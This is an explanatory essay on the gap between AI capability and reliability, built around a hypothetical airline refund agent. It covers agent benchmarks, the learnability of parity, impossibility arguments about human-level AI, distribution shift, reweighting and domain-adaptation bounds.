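# What AI can do in principle, what works in practice, and how brittleness limits its use

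## What does it mean to say that an AI system can do a task?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work people associate with thinking, such as reading a letter, recognising a face or writing code. Developers build most of today's systems with machine learning, adjusting a program on a large body of examples instead of writing its rules by hand. These systems often do a task well in a demonstration and then disappoint in daily use. People who argue about them tend to misunderstand each other, because "it can do that" may mean that no law of nature prevents it, or that a business could hand over the work now. Part of the gap between these two meanings is brittleness, a sharp loss of performance after a change that a competent person would handle.

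Refunding airline tickets is a useful example for examining what "can" means, because the work is ordinary and the rules are written down. A customer writes that their plans have changed or their flight was cancelled. Someone looks up the booking, decides whether the airline owes money, and pays or refuses. Suppose an AI agent does this work. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps by using tools, which here are the airline's booking and payment software.

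*τ-bench (airline, original)* simulates the job with fifty tasks in which a simulated customer wants a flight rebooked, a seat changed or a refund, and the agent has to talk with the customer and operate the booking software. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints rules for this kind of test. Customers may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or when the airline cancelled the flight, but the agent may not cancel a trip if the customer has already flown part of it. The booking software does not check these rules, so the agent has to. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a later version, the agent must also get an explicit yes before it changes a booking, refuse requests that break the policy, and transfer the customer to a human only when its tools cannot handle the request.

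### Models, data and test scores

The model is the part of the agent that determines what to write or do next. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input (the customer's message, the policy, the booking record) into an output. A training procedure sets the weights by going through many examples, called the training data, and adjusting the weights slightly each time to bring the output closer to the desired one. For a language model, the kind of model inside a refund agent, the training data is mostly text from the web and books, with smaller collections of good answers and practice tasks added later.

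A model can do well on its training examples by storing them. To find out whether it has learned anything more general, developers test it on examples they kept out of training, called the test set.

A distribution is the range of cases that occur and how often each occurs. For example, of every 100 refund claims an airline receives, 90 might be simple cancellations within a day of booking, and 10 might involve something more complicated, such as a grounded flight, a double charge or a death in the family. The training distribution is the one the training data came from. Inputs that are absent from it, or very rare in it, are out-of-distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use, and it has several formal types.

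If the test cases are a random sample of the claims the airline will receive next month, the share the agent gets right is a fair estimate of the share it will get right that month, and more cases make the estimate more precise. Otherwise, the score measures accuracy on a different set of claims. Suppose the agent handles 99% of simple cancellations correctly and 60% of messy ones. With the 90-to-10 mix of simple to messy claims, it is right on 95.1% of them. If a storm grounds half the fleet and the mix shifts to 40 to 60, its accuracy falls to 75.6%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

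Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, draws the general conclusion from software engineering. Two users of the very same program can see different failure rates, because one of them keeps sending it the inputs that trigger a fault. Engineers call the distribution of cases in use the operational profile. In simplified form,

P(failure on the next case) = Σ P(x) · F(x),

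where P(x) is the share of cases of kind x, F(x) is the chance that the system fails on such a case, and the sum runs over all kinds. A test set has its own P(x). The airline's customers have another.

The same formula explains why a list of known faults is a poor guide to performance. In Zhao's illustration, removing a hundred faults that each strike once in 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that strikes every five years prevents 0.2. The airline also needs to know which claims will go wrong, and even an accurate average doesn't show that. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) argues that aggregate scores give little idea of why a system failed some cases or how it will do on new cases that differ from the test. A buyer can test only a fraction of the work in advance.

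### Five claims about one refund agent

With this vocabulary, "AI can process refunds" comes apart into five claims:

1. Some possible machine could process refunds.
2. Developers could train a system of the present kind, a language model with tools, to process them.
3. A system has processed a refund correctly at least once.
4. A system processes refunds reliably under the airline's conditions of use.
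5. Using the system is worthwhile for the airline, and the law and the regulator permit it.

People regularly offer evidence for one of these as if it settled the next.

It is easy to accept that some machine could process refunds. Clerks do it by applying a written policy to a booking record, and a machine could do the same unless the clerks do something no machine could reproduce. This argument is strong and covers most office work, but it doesn't identify a particular machine or establish how much data or computing power building one would take. Someone who concludes that language models will learn a task because it is "only information processing" has assumed that today's training methods will produce any ability a machine could have in principle.

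Similar tasks provide better evidence that developers could train such a system. If language models already rebook flights and answer questions about baggage rules, refunds look within reach. How close they are depends on whether the missing capability is latent or absent. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) describes latent capabilities as those that the right prompt or some steering can draw out of an existing model, and absent ones as those that take explicit training. A model that mishandles refunds because its instructions omit the policy is much easier to fix than one that loses track of a five-leg itinerary.

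Either way, this is still a claim about the future, though it is easy to mistake for a report of what has already happened. Salesforce (2025), which sells customer service software, announced that Air India's first use of its AI agents would help resolve one class of refund issues faster. The announcement is good evidence that airlines want such an agent, but weak evidence that the agent had processed a refund.

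A recorded success usually shows that a system has done the task once, but the record has to be sound. In December 2025 the maintainers of a public leaderboard for the airline test, *TAU-bench Airline*, removed one agent's results because its file of worked examples contained cases from the test itself. An agent with such a file may be copying an answer. Answer keys can also be wrong. Of the original fifty tasks, 24 have known faults in their grading or wording, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26. Some of the faulty keys called for cancelling flights that the policy forbids cancelling, so an agent had to break the policy to be marked successful on those tasks.

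A single success may also be luck. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) divides tasks into three groups by a model's chance of success: tasks where success is nearly impossible, tasks the model solves reliably, and a high-variance group in between. One success shows that a task is probably not in the first group, but it doesn't show which of the other two the task belongs to.

Researchers disagree about whether a single success counts as a capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* reserves the word for behaviour that holds up across similar questions and small changes of wording, and *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise requires a stable pattern over many similar cases. These stricter definitions avoid treating a lucky guess as a skill. But they already include some reliability, so they narrow by definition the gap between what a system has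 done and what it does routinely. The looser usage separates the two by defining capability as what a system can do on at least some attempts under favourable conditions, and reliability as how consistently and predictably it performs under the conditions of use.

A demonstration is one conversation chosen by the vendor, so showing that an agent is reliable takes a different kind of evidence, and much more of it. Zhao's example of a proper claim for a customer-support system specifies the customers, the version of the service, what counts as a serious failure, and a threshold of 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations end in such a failure. Even if the agent never fails, the airline needs about 119 independent conversations, representative of its customers, to support that claim. Fifty conversations without a serious failure would still be compatible with a failure rate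 of nearly 6%.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) takes its idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. Its criteria are whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, whether it still works when conditions change, whether its stated confidence predicts failure, and how much damage its failures do. A high success rate doesn't guarantee reliability in any of these respects, and a system can be reliable without being very capable. For example, a web form that refunds any booking less than 24 hours old and rejects everything else is highly reliable, but it can't correct a double charge.

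Whether to use the agent depends partly on money. Suppose a clerk costs $8 per claim, the agent costs 50 cents, and a wrong decision costs $200 to fix. The airline saves money if the agent makes fewer than 3.75 more mistakes per hundred claims than the clerk does. If each mistake costs $2,000 to fix, that limit falls to 0.375.

An agent too unreliable to work alone may still be worth using if it drafts decisions that a clerk can check in seconds, so the last claim on the list is not simply a stricter version of the one before it. *READY or Not* (2026), a work on deploying agents in organisations, values an agent partly by how much human review is needed to meet a reliability target. Two agents that succeed equally often on their own can therefore differ in value if one is better at flagging which cases to hand over. But reviewers also make mistakes. If they are right 90% of the time, and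 the agent is no more accurate on the cases it keeps, the airline cannot get above 90% accuracy however it divides the work.

Whether a system is allowed to do a task is a separate question. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2024) requires airlines that cancel or significantly change a flight to automatically refund passengers who do not accept an alternative. Refunds are due within 7 business days for credit card payments and 20 calendar days for other payments. An airline would violate this rule if its agent decided every claim correctly but left a third of them waiting a month for human review.

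The airline is also responsible for what its software tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a chatbot on the airline's website had told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, although the airline's own policy page ruled this out. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission", and it was ordered to pay $812.02. One wrong answer does not prove that AI cannot handle refunds, though the case is sometimes cited as proof of this, just as one right answer would not prove that AI handles them reliably. Air Canada also never explained what kind of chatbot it was, so the decision is evidence about liability and hardly any about language models.

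### Two kinds of failure

Suppose the refund agent is now in service and has got two claims wrong.

In one of them, the airline had given the flight a new number after selling the ticket. Under US regulations that counts as a cancellation, and the passenger is due a refund. On December 5, 2025, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that it would not enforce this rule if the passenger is rebooked on the renumbered flight and it operates without significant change or delay. It has since extended that policy while it works on a new definition. Suppose the airline changed its own refund policy to match. An agent whose examples all predate the change, and whose instructions nobody updated, will keep paying these claims, probably every time, because the case is unlike its training data.

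The other customer had cancelled eleven hours after booking, and nothing about the claim was unusual. The agent refused to pay, but paid when the customer sent the same message again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and in a task with many steps, a small early difference can lead to a different decision.

Both customers would call the agent unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical model that at first solves nine out of ten tasks on every attempt. After one change, it solves six tasks every time and the other four never, so it has lost capability. After a different change, it still solves each of the nine tasks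 on at least one of four attempts, but none on all four, so it has kept its capability and lost reliability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) call these levels of capability and reliability a model's ceiling and floor, and measure them through repeated attempts at the same task.

The two kinds of failure need different responses. Asking again about the renumbered flight won't help, because the agent will most likely give the same wrong answer. An updated policy would help, as would a rule that sends all renumbered flights to a clerk. No such rule exists for the eleven-hour cancellation. The agent can already handle this kind of claim, but the airline cannot tell in advance which of ten thousand identical claims it will get wrong. The airline therefore has to check them all, run each one several times, or accept the losses.

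Real failures do not always fit one of these two kinds. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that understands "cancel my subscription" but mishandles "end my plan". The second wording could be described as unlike the training data, or as an ordinary request that the agent handles inconsistently. Zhao treats such wordings as versions of a single demand, and on that view the important question is how often real customers use each. Some errors are of neither kind. An agent can get a common case wrong in the same way every time, and a single failed test item may be due to ambiguous wording or a bug in the program that reads the answer. Outsiders can rerun a task to see whether the answers vary, but they can seldom inspect the training data, so the claim that a model had never seen anything like the task is often a guess.

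We therefore need evidence to tell how much each kind contributes to the trouble people have when they use AI. If unfamiliar inputs cause most of the trouble, it will mainly affect airlines whose business keeps changing, and an airline with stable routes and rules will see little of it. If inconsistency causes most of it, both kinds of airline will have the same problem, even on their simplest claims.

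## Why does possibility in principle not settle what can be built?

Arguments that machine intelligence is possible usually start from the brain, a physical system whose behaviour follows from physical law. If computers can simulate any physical process, then some computer could do whatever a brain does. That condition is an assumption, though a respectable one. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a reader's essay on a sceptical book discussed below, cites the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, under which, if quantum mechanics is enough to describe reality, quantum computers can emulate every process that can physically occur.

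Even some firm sceptics accept that a machine could in principle think like a person. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) grants that human thought is a form of computation, but argues that nobody can feasibly build such a machine. It quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

The argument from physics leaves open how much data and computing power AI would need, what method would find the right program, and how long the search would take. Simulating every molecule in a clerk's head might take more computers than anyone will ever own. Evolution produced brains, so at least one solution exists, but it took hundreds of millions of years, and no company can rerun it.

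### What a network can represent and what training can find

The same gap appears in the mathematics of neural networks, the programs behind most current AI. A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function called the activation function. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

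The universal approximation theorem, which mathematicians first proved around 1989, concerns networks with a single hidden layer. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any margin of error above zero. For almost any choice of activation function σ, there is a number of units N and a set of weights u, w and b for which

f(x) ≈ Σ u_j · σ(w_j · x + b_j)

holds within that margin for every input x in the set, where the sum runs over the N units. People sometimes cite this as proof that neural networks can learn anything. But the theorem puts no useful limit on N. A function of 50 bits (ones and zeros) that follows no pattern has 2^50 separate answers, about 10^15, and a network that computes it has to store them all in some form. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the weights.

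Finding the weights can be the harder part even when the network is tiny. The standard example is parity, the question of whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd. For three bits, let s be the number of ones, and let r(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

r(s) − 2r(s − 1) + 2r(s − 2)

equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 as s goes from 0 to 3, which is the right answer each time. Each extra bit needs one more bend in the zigzag, and so one more unit. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, give the general result: n + 1 hidden units are enough for n bits. For 50 bits, that is 51 units.

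Suppose a developer trains the network on random 50-bit strings labelled odd or even, instead of setting the weights by hand. The usual method, gradient descent, starts from random weights, calculates how the average error would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. This works well when partly right weights give partly right answers, which isn't the case for parity. Flipping any one bit flips the answer, so a network that used 49 of the 50 bits perfectly and ignored the last would be right only half the time.

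Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) quantified this in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. In their version, the label is the parity of some unknown subset of the bits, and n bits have 2^n subsets. They proved that the gradients these subsets would produce at the same weights have a variance of at most G²/2^n, where G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. For n = 50, the gradients therefore typically differ by no more than one 30-millionth of G. The random noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so it takes roughly 2^50 examples for that difference to stand out from the noise. A single training step would then take about 36 years at a million examples a second. The bound holds for any architecture, so a bigger network doesn't help. In their experiments, training did no visibly better than chance once the input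 reached around 30 bits.

Parity can be hard to learn even when there is no unknown subset to find. Shoshani and Shamir proved that parity over all the bits is exponentially hard for a standard network with one hidden layer, trained by a noisy form of gradient descent from the usual bell-curve random weights. But the growth rate they guarantee is much slower than 2^n, and the theorem's constants are too loose to prove anything about 50 bits, so the evidence at that size comes from experiments.

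Yet parity is easy for other methods. Each labelled string is a linear equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. A little over 50 random strings are normally enough to identify the subset, and a laptop can solve the equations immediately by Gaussian elimination, the method schoolchildren use for simultaneous equations.

Small changes to the training can also help gradient descent succeed. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, proved that a two-layer network learns the parity of all its bits in a manageable number of steps if its weights start at exactly +1 or −1. If the starting weights are drawn from a bell curve, the same network does no better than guessing. Including intermediate results in the training data also helps, because each step then involves only a couple of bits. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently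 with Chain of Thought*, found that a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network inside language models, learned parity in a single update with such data.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer in a way closer to how developers train language models. They gave it 50-bit strings. A quarter of the examples showed the running parity after each bit, and the rest showed only the answer. After about ten million examples, the model's most likely response was still a short guess, right half the time. But it had also learned the long method, which it used in about a quarter of randomly sampled responses. The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely, and rewarded correct final answers. Because long responses were nearly always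 correct, they soon replaced the guesses, and accuracy reached 100% after relatively few further examples. Developers of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 used the same two stages.

A statement like "neural networks can't learn parity" is therefore incomplete, because the difficulty depends on the combination of task, data and training method, and changing any of them may remove it. But someone has to find the right change, and most useful tasks have no equivalent of Gaussian elimination to show that an efficient solution exists.

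### No free lunch

One might hope for a learning method good enough to work on any problem. The no-free-lunch theorem rules that out.

Suppose an airline sorts refund claims by three yes-or-no questions: whether the customer cancelled within 24 hours, whether the airline cancelled the flight, and whether the customer has flown part of the trip. That makes eight kinds of claim. An agent has seen the correct decision for five of them and has to guess the other three. There are 2^3 = 8 ways to decide those three, all consistent with what the agent has seen. If all eight are equally likely, every method of guessing gets 1.5 of the three right on average. This is an example of the general theorem that, averaged over every rule that could have produced the correct answers, all learning methods are equally accurate on cases they have not seen.

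The standard reply is that airlines don't choose their policies at random. Real rules have structure, and a method can do well by preferring the kinds of pattern that real problems tend to have. Researchers call this preference an inductive bias. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the example of convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across a whole image. They are easy to train on photographs because an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears. Citing David Hume, Guerzhoy adds that whether learning from experience works at all depends on what our universe happens to be like.

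The reply is right, but it limits what a success can prove. If a method does well on one set of problems, its bias suits those problems. This doesn't guarantee that it will do well on problems with a different structure. An airline may create such problems when it rewrites its policy.

### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

Some researchers argue that the obstacles exist even in principle. The most formal version of this argument is a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size, so even moderately large cases would take astronomically long.

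They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution of situations and the ways people behave in them. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program, no longer than some limit, that behaves in a human-like way. They make the conditions generous. The data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, present or future, and a suitable program certainly exists. The standard is low as well. If A(s) is the program's behaviour in situation s, B the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those a person might show in s, the program needs only

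P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε,

where ε is a small margin that must not shrink too fast as situations become more complex. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, the program has to pick one of those five slightly more than 5% of the time. Dr. Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed on every try.

The proof works by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies labelled strings of bits and promises that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that no fast method can tell these two cases apart, assuming, as most results of this kind do, that the hardest problems in the class NP have no fast solution. Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it on the labelled strings, test the resulting program on fresh ones,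 and repeat this several times. If the best program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if none did, the labels must be unpredictable. She could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so her learning method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI produced within the next few decades is at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They extend this to parts of the mind such as language and perception, because if engineers could build those parts and join them quickly, they would have a fast way to build the whole mind.

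Guerzhoy objects that "distribution" changes meaning partway through the argument. It refers to human behaviour in the task description, but in the proof it refers to any distribution that a fast program can sample from. That includes the artificial ones in Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues themselves describe as having no special connection to human cognition. A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and useless on these artificial distributions. The contradiction arises only if the method has to work on every distribution the proof allows, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method does.

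He also shows that the same argument would rule out tasks that machines have already learned. Every step still holds if we replace "human-like AI" with "recognising the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled images, yet a neural network learned to classify those photographs well in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning whether an image is darker than average grey.

Van Rooij and colleagues' idealised conditions may not make Dr. Ingenia's job easier than the real one. Perfect data make it easier, but having to cope with every distribution makes it harder, perhaps enormously so, and nobody has shown which effect is larger. The researchers call their result a lower bound and could argue that the real job must be at least as hard, but that argument assumes the idealised job is easier overall.

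A repaired proof would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that learning it is hard. One might start from the fact that people can compute cryptographic hash functions and carry out other algorithms whose outputs are very hard to learn from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people generally need pen and paper to do this. If the training data include the written steps, learning may become much easier, as it does with parity.

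The published proof fails, but nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is feasible either. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have done so, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that human-level AI is inevitable.

### Can mathematics model a mind?

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue on different grounds that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible. Their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, is now in its second edition and is the one the Astral Codex Ten reader reviewed. Their reasons are mathematical. They hold that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that no mathematical model of such a system can run inside a computer. Saba (2022) reviewed the book and called it perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI.

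*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) sets out Landgrebe and Smith's argument. They believe that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a model that can predict the system's behaviour. They argue that such models fail for complex systems because averages over time and space lose essential information, and because the system's next state depends on much more than the last step or two. Language is their main example. The meaning of a remark depends on the speakers, their shared history and their intentions at that moment, so "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material".

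Rapaport's main reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that they don't prove their claim. They compare it to Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but their evidence is that known mathematics can't model complex systems. They dismiss the possibility of new mathematics largely by citing physicists who thought it hopeless. Smith told the University at Buffalo that the necessary advance would be more significant than the invention of calculus, which may be true but doesn't show that the advance is impossible.

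The step about emulation is even weaker, because a machine can produce the same results as a person by a different process, and most AI researchers aim only for that. The machine doesn't have to be perfect, either. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, whereas Rapaport would compare their serious accidents with those of human drivers. People also manage to act in a complex world with incomplete models of it.

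Landgrebe and Smith held that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network that responds appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. Developers have since trained language models on text, without a model of the brain, and these models hold long conversations on almost any subject. The models still make mistakes, so Landgrebe and Smith can still say that "any" conversation remains out of reach. But the claim that useful conversation requires an emulated brain is no longer credible. Their point about training material has held up better. If situations keep arising that no past sample represents, a system trained on past samples may fail in them, and researchers can measure how often that happens.

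### Worst cases and particular tasks

The results of 2025 and 2026 do not contradict the theorems. Parity is still exponentially hard for the training methods that the proofs cover, and no learning method is best on every problem. But forecasts based on such theorems have fared badly.

Mathematics is the clearest case. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) argues from complexity theory that discovering proofs is inherently hard. One of its premises is that the complexity of a general problem, deciding which statements have proofs, accurately measures this difficulty. AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. These results are consistent with complexity theory, and the weak point in the argument is that premise, because the general problem includes every statement anyone could write down, while mathematicians work on a small and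 highly structured selection.

A worst-case theorem shows that a method will be slow or wrong on some inputs, but not that anyone will meet those inputs. Guerzhoy's example is satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The general problem is intractable on the usual assumption, but a computer can solve it quickly if each condition in the formula involves only two variables. One therefore has to examine a particular formula to show that it is hard.

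The airline's refund claims might contain a hidden parity problem, but this is unlikely because clerks decide them all day by applying a written policy. The airline can't learn from any of these theorems whether its agent will get 80% or 99.9% of claims right. It would learn much more from the 119 representative test conversations in Zhao's example.

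## Why do models fail on data unlike their training data?

The airline can learn from those 119 conversations only if next month's customers resemble the ones it sampled. Training has the same weakness because it doesn't control what the model does with inputs unlike the training data.

To put this exactly, let x be an input, y the correct answer and h(x) the model's answer. P is the training distribution and Q the distribution of cases in use. The model's expected error under P is

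R_P(h) = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(h(x), y),

where the sum runs over every possible pair of input and correct answer, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. R_Q(h) is the same sum with Q in place of P. Training makes R_P small, and an ordinary test set estimates R_P, but the airline bears the cost of R_Q. A shift can also help. If almost every claim became a simple cancellation, the refund agent's accuracy would rise towards 99%. But training selects a model because it does well under P, so most large changes make it worse.

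### Three kinds of shift

One can split a distribution over inputs and answers in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

Researchers classify shifts between training data and new data by which of four probability distributions changes. P(x) is how often each input x occurs, and P(y | x) is the chance that y is the correct answer to x. P(y) is how often each answer y is correct, and P(x | y) is the mix of inputs that go with that answer.

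In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images differ in brightness and contrast, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. The storm that changed the refund agent's mix of claims also caused a covariate shift.

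In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. More patients have influenza in January than in July, but influenza causes the same symptoms in both months.

In concept shift, or concept drift, P(y | x) changes. A claim about a renumbered flight reads the same before and after the airline changes its policy, but the correct decision changes from paying to refusing. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students know, calls this perhaps the hardest of the three shifts to adapt to, because P(y | x) is what such a model tries to estimate. Concept shift is also hard to notice because the incoming claims look the same, so the airline finds out only by checking decisions.

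*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) points out that the difference between covariate and label shift is subtle. It often helps to ask whether the input causes the answer or the answer causes the input. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) discusses the view that P(y | x) tends to stay the same in the first case and to vary in the second. The facts of a refund claim determine the decision, so a new mix of claims is a covariate shift. A disease causes its symptoms, so an outbreak is a label shift. The outbreak also changes P(y | x), because the same cough is more likely to be influenza in January.

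### One test in two populations

Suppose a screening test has 90% sensitivity, which means that it flags 90% of people who have the disease, and 90% specificity, which means that it clears 90% of people who don't. A clinic develops the test on patients of whom 20% are ill, then offers it to the general public, of whom 2% are ill. For every 1,000 people, the results are:

| | 20% ill | 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
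| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 69% | 16% |

The test is the same, and it still gives the right answer for about 90% of the people who take it. But its positive results, which used to be correct about two times in three, are now correct about one time in six. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a program that cleared everybody would be right for about 98% of the public and would never find a sick person.

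The same arithmetic applies to fraud filters and any other system that looks for something rare. A natural sample contains too few positive cases, so developers often collect extra ones for training, which creates a label shift before the system is in use.

### Reweighting old data

A developer who knows the new mix of cases can sometimes make the old data stand in for it. The method, importance weighting, counts each old case more or less heavily depending on how much more common its kind is in use than in training. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) credits the formula to a paper that the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira published in 2000. For covariate shift, it is

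R_Q(h) = Σ P(x, y) · [Q(x) / P(x)] · ℓ(h(x), y).

The weight cancels P(x) and puts Q(x) in its place, and the other factor, P(y | x), is the same under both distributions.

The refund agent's test set had 90 simple claims and 10 messy ones, and the storm changed the mix to 40 and 60. Each simple claim therefore gets a weight of 0.4/0.9 = 4/9, and each messy one a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6. The weighted accuracy is

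0.9 × 4/9 × 99% + 0.1 × 6 × 60% = 75.6%,

which is the agent's accuracy during the storm, calculated without a single claim from the storm. Under label shift the weight depends on the answer alone, as *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) notes. In the screening example it is 2/20 = 0.1 for ill people and 98/80 = 1.225 for healthy ones, which turns 180 correct and 80 false alarms into 18 and 98. Developers can apply the same weights during training to fit a model to the new mix.

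The formula fails where P(x) is zero. If the old data contain no messy claims, there are none to reweight, and the agent's accuracy on messy claims could be anything from 0 to 100%. Reweighting therefore requires every input that occurs under Q to occur under P as well. *Stratified Learning* (2021) states this as a condition on the support of each distribution, roughly the set of inputs that can occur under it.

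Weighting becomes unreliable well before P(x) reaches zero. If a type of claim goes from one in 10,000 to one in 10, each such claim gets a weight of 1,000. A single one in a sample of 10,000 then carries a tenth of the total weight. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a model trained with weights like these can depend heavily on a single example. Even in the mild storm example, ten messy claims carry 60% of the weight, and by a common rule of thumb the hundred weighted claims are only as informative as about 26 unweighted ones.

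Developers also rarely know P(x) and Q(x). Hardly any email or photograph occurs twice, so developers have to estimate the ratio with another model, which *Mandoline* (2021) describes as difficult for complex data. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) says that much of the theory still assumes the ratio has an upper limit or is known exactly. Reweighting doesn't help in a concept shift, because the old answers are wrong.

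### A limit on how much worse a model can get

Without labelled data from the new setting, a developer might still want to know how bad the error could be. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the classic result. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the mail of existing users (the source, S) and then serves a new user (the target, T). Apart from a term for sampling error, the result is

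ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The terms ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the model's error rates on the source and the target, the same quantities as R_P and R_Q above.

The middle term measures the distance between the two sets of inputs. Any two models of the kind the developer is considering will disagree at some rate on the source's mail and at some rate on the target's. The largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of models, is ½ d. Calculating it requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a distance of this kind by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more accurate the classifier, the greater the distance.

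The last term, λ, is the best single model's error on the source plus its error on the target. It is small if users agree about what counts as spam. Suppose the new user wants to read newsletters that everyone else marks as spam, and newsletters make up a fifth of all mail. Any filter is then wrong about each newsletter for either the new user or the old ones, so λ is at least 20%, even if the new user's mail is otherwise identical and the distance is zero. Training on more of the old users' mail would not reduce λ.

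To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint model. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree at most ½ d more often on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

The bound is an upper limit on the model's error on the target, so the actual error may be much lower. If the three terms add up to more than 100%, the bound guarantees nothing. Estimating λ also requires labels from the target, which developers usually lack. This matters for methods that shrink the distance by making the two domains look alike inside the network. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites evidence that λ can be much higher in such a network than in an ordinary one, which may cancel the benefit.

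Another version of the bound replaces λ with the average difference between the correct answers in the source and target domains. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this difference has no definite value where the two domains don't overlap, because the source data don't determine a correct answer for an input that never occurs in the source. They instead match source inputs with nearby target inputs and compare the correct answers within each pair, which developers can do with real samples.

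The bound requires assuming that the model's output changes only gradually as the input changes, and it becomes loose for models whose answers can flip after a small change in the input. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that some assumption is unavoidable.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but does not determine the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognised cows on grassland but failed when the cows stood on a beach. It also describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The classifier had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than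 at others.

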